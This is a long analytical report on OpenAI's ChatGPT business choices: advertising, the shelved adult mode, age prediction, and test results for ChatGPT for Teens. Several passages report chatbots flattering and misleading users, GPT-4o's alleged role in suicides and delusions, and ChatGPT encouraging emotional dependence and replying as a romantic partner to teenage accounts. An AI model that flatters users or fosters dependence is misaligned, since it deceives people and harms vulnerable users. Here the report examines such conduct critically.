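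OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o shows how strong the demand for a warm chatbot can be. The company removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained that the replacement was cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 friendlier and said its tests found no increase in sycophancy. The decision to restore GPT-4o for subscribers suggests that charging for a chatbot does not remove the pressure to please users.

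OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, despite a campaign by devoted users to keep it. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people, some of them deeply upset.

Retiring GPT-4o is evidence that OpenAI will act against what some customers want, but the decision cost the company little. Keeping an old model available uses computing power, and few people would have cancelled a subscription over its removal. By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits from families and users who alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. Cost and legal exposure explain the retirement at least as well as concern about dependence. The cuts in sycophancy and in poor answers about emotional reliance are better evidence of concern, because they affected the model nearly everybody used.

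### OpenAI's promises about adverts

Altman had once described advertising as a "last resort". In January 2026, according to Storyboard18, an Indian trade publication, he cited the enormous cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who would rather not pay. On 16 January, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) tests of adverts on the free plan and on Go, a subscription costing $8 a month in the United States. The more expensive plans would stay ad-free.

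OpenAI set out five principles in the announcement, along with separate limits for its test.

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Advertising will support wider access to AI | How much of the income goes towards free access |
| Answers | Adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers | How outsiders could check this |
| Privacy | Advertisers cannot see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them user data | How much OpenAI itself uses conversations to choose adverts |
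| Control | Users can turn off personalised adverts, and there will always be a way to avoid adverts | What users must pay or give up to avoid them |
| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust before revenue | Whether it has targets for daily use |
| Children and sensitive topics | "During our test", no adverts for accounts that OpenAI knows or predicts belong to under-18s, or near topics such as health and politics | What happens after the test |

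OpenAI can keep its promise about time spent by not rewarding long conversations and still try to get more people to open the app each day, as the reported target for daily users would have required.

The limits for children and sensitive topics are also weaker than the five principles, because OpenAI tied them to a test. They also depend on software recognising a teenager or a sensitive conversation. In NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, critics asked how ChatGPT could reliably identify sensitive topics among billions of highly personal questions.

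### Rollout and revenue

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that free-plan users could opt out of adverts by accepting fewer daily messages. In late March, the company announced plans to expand the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

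OpenAI introduced a tool that let businesses buy adverts themselves (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, counted advertisers in 63 listed countries by 24 September, up from only the United States in April.

ChatGPT's advertising income has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, reported an annualised $1 billion less than 200 days after the adverts launched. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the figure had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the $3 billion figure may have been a seasonal peak.

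Even $3 billion a year in advertising revenue would be only $750 million a quarter, compared with OpenAI's total third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (October 2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Advertising would then bring in about $2.50 a year per user, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. The figure for users who see adverts must be somewhat higher, because the 1.2 billion include subscribers to advert-free plans.

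OpenAI currently has little to gain from adverts that drive away subscribers or worry its business customers. That will change if its advertising income keeps tripling every few months.

### What has changed since January

The way OpenAI chooses adverts has become more commercial. In February it said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant advert first. Its help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", in which the advertiser's bid also counts. The page recommends an opening bid of $3 to $5 per click.

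Suppose one company bids $5 and has a relevance score of 0.4, while another bids $3 and scores 0.8. Multiplying each bid by its relevance score gives 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins. In a standard auction of this kind, it would pay just enough to stay ahead, or $2.50 a click. A less relevant advertiser could still win by bidding more.

Payment by the click makes the incentives less simple than critics of advertising sometimes suggest, because OpenAI may earn several dollars from a short conversation about running shoes and nothing from a long one about loneliness. But advertisers can also pay each time someone sees an advert, which does reward more use.

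OpenAI originally put adverts below ChatGPT's answers. Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that in October it began testing adverts that appear while ChatGPT is still working on a response. This doesn't break the January promise, because OpenAI had said only that it would start with adverts below answers.

Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT uses past chats to choose adverts. In February, OpenAI said it matched adverts to the current topic, past chats and previous reactions to adverts. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the company used the current conversation but not past chats or memories. OpenAI may have stopped using past chats, or the difference may come from users' settings or local rules. If OpenAI did stop, this would be a rare change in users' favour that also made adverts less valuable.

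OpenAI has not announced any change to the five principles. When it launched the test, it listed three things that would "always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. The list did not include the promise about time spent, although OpenAI has not withdrawn it. That promise may be the most at risk if the company comes under pressure to earn more from each free user.

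### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's reply

On 4 February 2026, a few days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of advertising. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and unrequested product placements. The company argued that people discuss deeply personal matters with Claude, and that adverts would give the company a reason to prolong conversations even if they did not influence the answers. It also said it would explain its reasons openly if it reconsidered.

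Anthropic used the pledge in its marketing. Its first Super Bowl campaign focused on OpenAI's adverts, according to *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The commercials showed a chatbot interrupting personal advice to promote a product.

Altman called the commercials funny but dishonest, because OpenAI had promised never to run adverts in that way. He argued that advertising lets OpenAI serve the many people who can't afford a subscription, and said that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. His remark about Anthropic was unfair, since Claude also has a free version, though it has far fewer users than ChatGPT's.

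OpenAI's broader argument is reasonable up to a point, because someone who can't pay is probably better off with a capable chatbot that shows some adverts than with a much weaker one. But $3 billion a year from advertising would have covered less than a tenth of OpenAI's costs in 2025, so investors and other customers are still paying for much of the free service.

Anthropic's pledge may be sincere, but so far it has cost the company little revenue because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. The pledge will test Anthropic's values better if Claude ever has as many free users as ChatGPT. The pledge also does not stop Claude from flattering people, as the study by Cheng and colleagues shows.

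### Have adverts changed ChatGPT's answers?

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay on 11 February 2026. She objected to adverts based on what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, though she didn't consider advertising wrong in itself. She argued that people had shared these things because they thought ChatGPT had no hidden motive, and that such adverts could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

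Hitzig expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones might not, because advertising would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. She pointed to Facebook's abandoned promises about users' control of their data. Her alternatives included charging businesses more to fund free access, and giving an independent body binding power over how OpenAI uses personal data. The first ten months are consistent with what she expected of the early adverts, but are too short to test her concern about later ones.

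There is no good public evidence so far that adverts have changed ChatGPT's answers. An unofficial guide, *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, describes a December 2025 report by The Information about internal mock-ups in which answers might give priority to sponsored content. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its plans, and they show only that someone considered the idea.

OpenAI says it chooses adverts separately from writing answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system searches for adverts that match the conversation, a language model nominates candidates, and ChatGPT still replies if the advertising service fails. This design makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer, but it doesn't prevent OpenAI from training future models to give answers that happen to bring in more advertising income.

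OpenAI reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the adverts. But trust is a poor test of whether answers are biased. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people put more trust in the chatbot that misled them about their own behaviour. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees the adverts, which is a separate question from whether adverts alter the answers.

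Outside researchers could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from accounts with and without adverts, and compare how often it recommends advertisers. That would detect direct favouritism, but not a change in training that affected both groups of accounts. To look for such a change, they could run Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy tests on each new version of ChatGPT and compare the trend with that of Claude, which has no adverts.

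## OpenAI plans and shelves an adult mode for ChatGPT

Besides selling advertising, OpenAI could earn more from ChatGPT's huge audience by letting adults use it for things the company had previously forbidden. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults who had verified their age, a feature that became known as adult mode. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026, the same week it announced the closure of its video app, Sora.

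### The proposal and the case for it

GZERO Media reported on an earlier document in which OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer erotica and other adult content to users of a suitable age.

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) set out the principle that OpenAI should "treat our adult users like adults". He wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't flirt much by default but should if an adult asks, and that it should help an adult who wants to write a fictional story about suicide. Teenagers would get stricter rules in both cases.

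Altman announced a product change based on this principle in a post on X on 14 October. According to *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026), he wrote that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. He said OpenAI could now relax most of them, and that erotica would follow in December. Critics objected at once. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman replied by comparing the plan to film ratings that keep children out but let adults choose.

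This argument is fairly strong for written erotica, which adults can buy in bookshops and which need not involve any real person. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* points out that many people already use chatbots for sexual role play, whether or not the rules allow it. If the large companies refuse to offer it, some of these users will go to smaller services that attract less scrutiny.

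The argument is weaker for a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner. Amanda Askell, who works on philosophical questions at Anthropic, responded to the announcement by saying that AI romance worried her more than AI erotica because it could make users very vulnerable to the company. Adult mode could easily have combined the two, since ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and Altman had also promised a more human-like version that would act like a friend if users wanted one.

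Altman knew that sexual content could be good for business. In August 2025, the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning the AI race. He said that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, and he agreed that one would increase the time people spent there. The adult mode that OpenAI later designed had no avatar, so he did not strictly go back on his word. But he announced it amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026).

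### From a December launch to an indefinite delay

Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) said that Altman's post was unplanned and that OpenAI's press team had no warning. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight researchers and other experts to advise it on wellbeing and AI.

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December as planned. After Google's latest Gemini model topped several rankings, Altman declared a "code red" that reassigned teams to improving the main ChatGPT product. OpenAI rescheduled adult mode for the first quarter of 2026, and the delay also gave it more time to work on age checks.

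In January, OpenAI briefed its council on the plan, and all eight members objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* describes the meeting, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting. The advisers thought that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the age checks. One, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it would go ahead. Some employees also worried about compulsive use and users drifting towards more extreme material.

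In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it had work that mattered to more users. By the middle of the month, it had limited the planned feature to text. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that a spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography. The limit would have prevented fake nude pictures of real people, which had caused a scandal for xAI's Grok, but would have done little about emotional dependence, which can develop through text alone.

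OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce written erotica reliably. When they trained models on sexual material, the models also wrote scenes involving bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

On 26 March, OpenAI confirmed that it had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment to AI. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica still applied. OpenAI has not announced a revival since.

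### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI planned to use age prediction to help decide who could use adult mode, and now uses it to decide which accounts get ChatGPT's version for teenagers. The company began introducing age prediction on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the software uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and the age the user has given. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. Predictions can change, so an account may move to the teenage version after months in the version for adults.

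When the software is unsure, ChatGPT is supposed to default to the teenage version, which restricts sexual and romantic role play, among other things. An adult wrongly placed there can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms a user's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

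OpenAI may have slightly narrowed the right to appeal. In January, it said that adults placed in the teenage version by mistake would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. On its help page, it now promises this only to adults whose accounts were moved there after an updated age prediction. Others have to check whether their account offers verification.

Teenagers whom the software mistakes for adults have little reason to complain, so OpenAI will hear far more about adults mistaken for teenagers. This makes outside testing especially useful for finding the teenagers it has missed. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on tests from October in which the protections for teenagers did not work as promised.

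### The reported error rates

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's software had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that roughly 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the software would have misclassified

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million minors a week.

These would be largely the same people each week. The true number may also be lower, since users who say at sign-up that they are under 18 automatically get the protections. If OpenAI measured the 12% only among minors who had not said so, that rate would apply to fewer than 100 million people.

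Published accounts differ on how adult mode would have checked users' ages, which affects how many of these minors could have opened it. Ekpotu wrote that users would have to verify their age in the settings and then switch the feature on. If that meant showing an ID, most teenagers whom the software had mistaken for adults would have failed this second check. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI was relying on age prediction rather than strict identity checks, in which case those teenagers could have opened adult mode without a second check. ChatGPT's current settings do not offer verification to accounts already treated as adult, which is closer to The Next Web's description.

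Other reports gave an error rate of about 10%, probably referring to the same problem. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, which summarises the Financial Times, puts the rate at "higher than ten percent", which is consistent with 12%. The Next Web rounded the figure to about 10% and took it to mean that the software might misclassify one in ten of all users, which is a very different claim. With 900 million weekly users, 100 million of them minors, a 10% error rate overall would mean 90 million mistakes. At the 12% rate, only 12 million of those would be minors classed as adults, so the other 78 million would be misclassified adults, or nearly 10% of all adult users. The 12% figure is more useful because it refers specifically to minors classed as adults.

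OpenAI replied that its software performed in line with industry standards and that no such system was perfect. This may well be true, but an error rate acceptable for hiding violent images may be too high for controlling access to erotica.

### What a stricter threshold would do

A company can reduce the number of minors it mistakes for adults without improving its software. If the software scores each account on how likely its owner is to be an adult, OpenAI can require a higher score before it gives someone the adult version. The numbers in this table are hypothetical, apart from the 12% and the 100 million minors, and assume 800 million adult users.

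| Score required | Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% (12 million) | 3% (24 million) |
| Medium | 6% (6 million) | 8% (64 million) |
| High | 2% (2 million) | 20% (160 million) |

Moving from the low threshold to the medium one keeps out 6 million more minors but misclassifies 40 million more adults, or about seven adults for each minor. The next step keeps out another 4 million minors but misclassifies another 96 million adults, or 24 for each minor. Misclassified adults must either accept a restricted product or give a selfie or ID to another company.

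OpenAI also loses money when it misclassifies adults as under 18, because it shows no adverts on those accounts. ChatGPT's advertising income has recently averaged about $2.50 per user each year, so misclassifying another 40 million adults would cost OpenAI about $100 million a year if none of them appealed. OpenAI can easily afford that, but annoyed subscribers might cost it more.

For adult mode, OpenAI could instead have required an ID only from users who wanted erotica. Altman had already called ID checks a worthwhile compromise on privacy in some cases. A teenager could still have used a parent's ID or login, but the 12% error rate would have mattered much less.

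### The closure of Sora and the turn towards business

In mid-March, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff that the company could not afford to be "distracted by side quests" and had to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. She called Anthropic's success in those markets a "wake-up call". The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to combine its chatbot, coding tool and web browser in one desktop program.

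Sora was the most visible product OpenAI dropped. OpenAI had launched the app in September 2025 as a social network for AI-generated videos, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. But by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and making videos took a lot of scarce computing power. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March and closed the app on 26 April. The decision ended a planned deal in which Disney would have invested $1 billion and licensed more than 200 characters. Disney's team learned of the decision half an hour after a joint meeting about Sora, according to Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026).

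At the staff meeting on 24 March, OpenAI also announced that Altman would no longer oversee safety and security directly. He would spend more time raising money and obtaining data centres, while the chief research officer, Mark Chen, took over safety and Greg Brockman took over security. The change shows that OpenAI most wanted its chief executive to work on funding and data centres, though it did not necessarily weaken the company's safety work.

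### Why OpenAI gave up on adult mode

Concern for children and vulnerable users cannot fully explain the timing. OpenAI went ahead in January despite its advisers' unanimous objections, and it presumably knew about its own error rate before the newspapers did. The change in March was that the public found out, through a Journal report published on 15 March, eleven days before OpenAI confirmed the hold. The company's own explanation concerned attachment and the effects of explicit chats, and it did not announce an accuracy target for age prediction to meet before a launch.

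Much of the legal risk also predated Altman's post. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, had sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into chatbots and minors. By March, at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI listed these lawsuits among the top risks to its business in an investor document that same week. Such risks matter more to a company preparing to go public.

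Staff and investors objected too. One senior employee left over the plan, and others asked how it served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". But *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) quoted a specialist who thought erotica would bring OpenAI "quick money", and the Journal reported that Altman expected it to increase growth and revenue. If the investors were right, OpenAI gave up little growth or revenue by shelving the plan.

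The move towards business customers fits the timing best. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) reported on 18 March that adult mode was "very much still on", but executives were still deciding which projects to cut, and eight days later it was on hold. OpenAI closed Sora the same week, which suggests that it was cutting back on risky or expensive consumer products. Computing costs probably mattered less for adult mode than for Sora, since text takes far less computing power than video.

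The change of strategy alone does not explain why OpenAI shelved adult mode, because in the same month the company announced that it would extend ChatGPT's adverts to more countries. Adverts brought in money without much legal risk, whereas adult mode combined uncertain income with lawsuits, bad publicity and a difficult training problem. Most likely, the turn towards business made OpenAI choose between its consumer projects in March, and safety and legal problems made adult mode an easy one to drop.

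If that is right, OpenAI gave some protection to teenagers who pay it nothing because it wanted to impress investors and companies. The advisers OpenAI had appointed to protect users' wellbeing had asked for the same result two months earlier and failed to get it.

A relaunch would provide better evidence of OpenAI's motives. Its own explanation would be more plausible if it brought adult mode back only after publishing the research it said it needed. If it relaunched without that research after its shares began trading or a rival started making money from erotica, that would support the commercial explanation.

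## OpenAI builds a version of ChatGPT for teenagers

OpenAI's terms let people use ChatGPT from the age of 13. Users under 18 need a parent's permission, but OpenAI does not check that they have it. When families began suing over harm to young people, OpenAI kept its teenage users rather than raising the minimum age to 18, the limit Anthropic sets for its own app. It promised teenagers special protections, and in August 2026 it brought most of these protections together as ChatGPT for Teens.

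### From the Raine lawsuit to a pledge

Adam Raine killed himself in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024 and later told it that he wanted to die. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a suicide note. OpenAI has denied the allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*. In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

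On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also said that it did not report users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy. A week later it announced parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. A parent who linked an account to a teenager's could block ChatGPT at certain hours and receive an alert if the teenager seemed to be in serious danger. This order of events fits the prediction that a profit-driven company will add most protections for free users only after lawsuits or bad publicity.

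OpenAI made its broadest promise to teenagers on 18 December 2025, when it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four principles. The first is to "put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals". The others are to encourage offline relationships, to treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and to be open with them about what to expect.

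OpenAI described the principles as its "intended model behavior" and said it would keep refining them. Because they are rules for a model, the "other goals" in the pledge are most naturally read as things like answering every question or giving users freedom. OpenAI did not promise to put teenagers' safety before growth, revenue or a new model's release date, though many parents would probably read the pledge that way.

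### What ChatGPT for Teens includes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, while facing multiple lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). It is a set of settings and instructions within the ordinary ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically enrols anyone who gives their age as 13 to 17 or whom its age-prediction software classifies as a minor.

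Teenagers cannot switch off ChatGPT's limits on graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. OpenAI also tightened its rules on how ChatGPT presents itself to teenagers. ChatGPT should avoid romantic talk, and should not foster dependence on it or suggest that it is conscious or feels anything.

The main feature for schoolwork is Study Mode, in which ChatGPT gives hints and asks questions instead of solving the problem. With Study Hours, a teenager or parent can choose times when new chats start in this mode. At other times, ChatGPT is supposed to suggest Study Mode when someone seems to be trying to avoid doing the work on an assignment. OpenAI also extended parental alerts, which already covered suicide, self-harm and violence, to eating disorders.

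In late October, OpenAI added to the package by announcing that it would give under-18s less practical information about weapons and publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

Child-safety advocates cautiously welcomed the launch at first. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky wrote that separate versions for minors were the right direction. They doubted that parental controls would help most families, because few parents had understood or used those on social media. They also noticed that teenagers could make ChatGPT's tone warmer and more enthusiastic, which is in some tension with a rule against encouraging emotional dependence.

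### How Common Sense Media tested it

Torney and Radesky wrote for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts that summer, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch.

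The first round, from 13 July to 17 August, used paid accounts registered to invented 13-year-olds with a linked parent and 17-year-olds without one. The second round, from 25 August to 28 September, added free accounts, other ages between 13 and 17, and accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

The largest part of the test concerned mental health. Three psychiatrists who treat children and adolescents reviewed 390 prompts in advance and judged that 201 called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply, and four clinical experts scored the quality of the answers. The institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. This omission matters more for the quality scores than for the record of whether an answer named a hotline.

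Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* discloses that the institute takes money from philanthropists and from industry, including the makers of some products it evaluates. The institute says it keeps complete editorial independence. Industry funding can raise the worry that a tester will be too lenient, but the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

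### Answers to teenagers in crisis

The table shows how ChatGPT answered the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of answers that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
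| Did at least one of these three things | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT therefore missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the psychiatrists wanted. The drop from 77% to 74% is only about six answers, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is more convincing, at about 20 answers, and came mostly from a few topics. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 64% to 32% on psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

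ChatGPT did better on suicide and self-harm than it did overall. It offered some crisis resource in 88% of these answers both before and after the launch, though it named a hotline less often, in 77% of cases instead of 88%. Common Sense Media requires 95% for its most serious categories of harm, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania. The verdict depends on the threshold, but a product that offers no crisis resource in about one in eight answers about suicide and self-harm clearly needs work.

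ChatGPT also almost stopped asking the questions a doctor would ask, such as whether the teenager felt faint or was safe right then. Nearly all the earlier answers to these prompts contained a question, compared with 13% of the later ones. Answers became about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on the matched prompts.

The clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and in places better than before the launch. ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother and repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician. It did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder at any point in the test.

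The teen features may not have caused the decline. Common Sense Media warned that any change in the underlying model between the two rounds would affect the comparison. OpenAI made such a change on 6 August, in the fourth week of the first round, when it replaced ChatGPT's everyday models, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes. In OpenAI's health tests, the new models' answers were about a fifth shorter than an earlier model's. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1% for the model that paying users received, although OpenAI saw no such decline among real users. So the new models probably caused at least part of the apparent effect of ChatGPT for Teens.

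### Parental alerts

To find out what triggers an alert, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent. They posed as four teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. All four described their problems explicitly within the first few exchanges, and the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, but no parent received one.

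The longer mental-health tests produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the topic, but didn't include the time of the conversation that triggered them. All four concerned accounts with many prompts over several weeks, so Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a single conversation.

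When OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors, it said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it added this to its help page. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. The delay can't explain the failures on the accounts linked for longer, but four alerts are too few to establish what triggers one. Parents who link an account because they are worried that evening would also want to know about the delay.

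OpenAI has some reason to send alerts sparingly. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have endangered a real girl in her situation. That risk doesn't explain why OpenAI sent no alerts about the other three. Common Sense Media reported that some AI mental-health apps built for teenagers had phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

### Homework and friendship

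Testers gave ChatGPT 40 homework tasks on each of two accounts, using a set of problems on Pythagoras' theorem and a history essay. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 tasks, although it displayed its new homework reminder in 91% of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of the tasks. With Study Mode on, it often displayed a button labelled "Show me the answer". A teenager could also bypass Study Hours by deleting the tag "@study" from a message.

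OpenAI accurately says that Study Hours sets how new chats start, and it defends the button as giving teenagers a say in how they learn. But OpenAI also promised in its launch post that ChatGPT would redirect teenagers who tried to shortcut an assignment. A reminder that students can dismiss with one click will redirect only those who already want to learn.

ChatGPT reliably refused romantic and sexual role play when the request was obvious, but it was worse at detecting a relationship implied by the question. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner. It also told testers its favourite colour. When one tester mentioned that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it reassured her that she didn't have to stop. Many answers were nearly identical to those it gave before the launch. Across almost 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two reminders to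 take a break, both in chats with more than 150 messages.

In a few cases, requests for feedback interrupted conversations about a crisis. One tester, playing a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, had to choose which of two answers she preferred. Another was asked to rate the app an hour into a conversation about an eating disorder. OpenAI gains very little from either request, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than a commercial decision.

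### Teenagers on adult accounts

All these protections depend on OpenAI knowing that a user is under 18. To test whether OpenAI could tell, Common Sense Media registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, asking about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version, even though ChatGPT acknowledged that one user was 13 and adapted its answers.

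The software may need longer than a week, since it takes into account how usage changes over time. Even so, OpenAI had promised in December to default to the teenage version whenever it was unsure of someone's age, and a user saying she is 13 is surely a reason for doubt. This result is also more robust than the comparison of crisis answers, because a change of model between July and September cannot explain it.

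Common Sense Media's test used accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area and did not examine voice conversations, image generation or group chats. It can't show how often real teenagers encounter these problems, or whether the protections have prevented harm.

### The under-18 scores

OpenAI began publishing its own teen safety scores in the August system card for GPT-5.6. It tests each model on difficult examples drawn from real use, including attempts to get around the rules. A higher score means the model followed OpenAI's standards for teenagers more closely. One category, emotional reliance, covers unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it.

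In August, the model for free users scored 0.927 on emotional reliance and 0.984 on sexual content. It scored 0.810 on eating disorders, up from 0.635 for the model it replaced. However, OpenAI said the model's teenage results overall were not statistically different from those of earlier models.

The next model for free users did much worse on two of these measures. It came in an update on 7 October, the day Common Sense Media published its assessment. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), reports scores of 0.734 for emotional reliance and 0.904 for sexual content. If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, the failure rate rose from about 7% to 27% for emotional reliance and from about 2% to 10% for sexual content.

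OpenAI explained that ChatGPT also screens content with a classifier, a separate program whose effect isn't included in the scores. Teenagers should therefore see bad answers less often than they occurred in the tests. The test examples are also deliberately hard, so the scores don't show that a quarter of ordinary conversations encourage dependence. OpenAI had also warned in August that its test questions and grading methods change over time, which can make scores from different system cards hard to compare.

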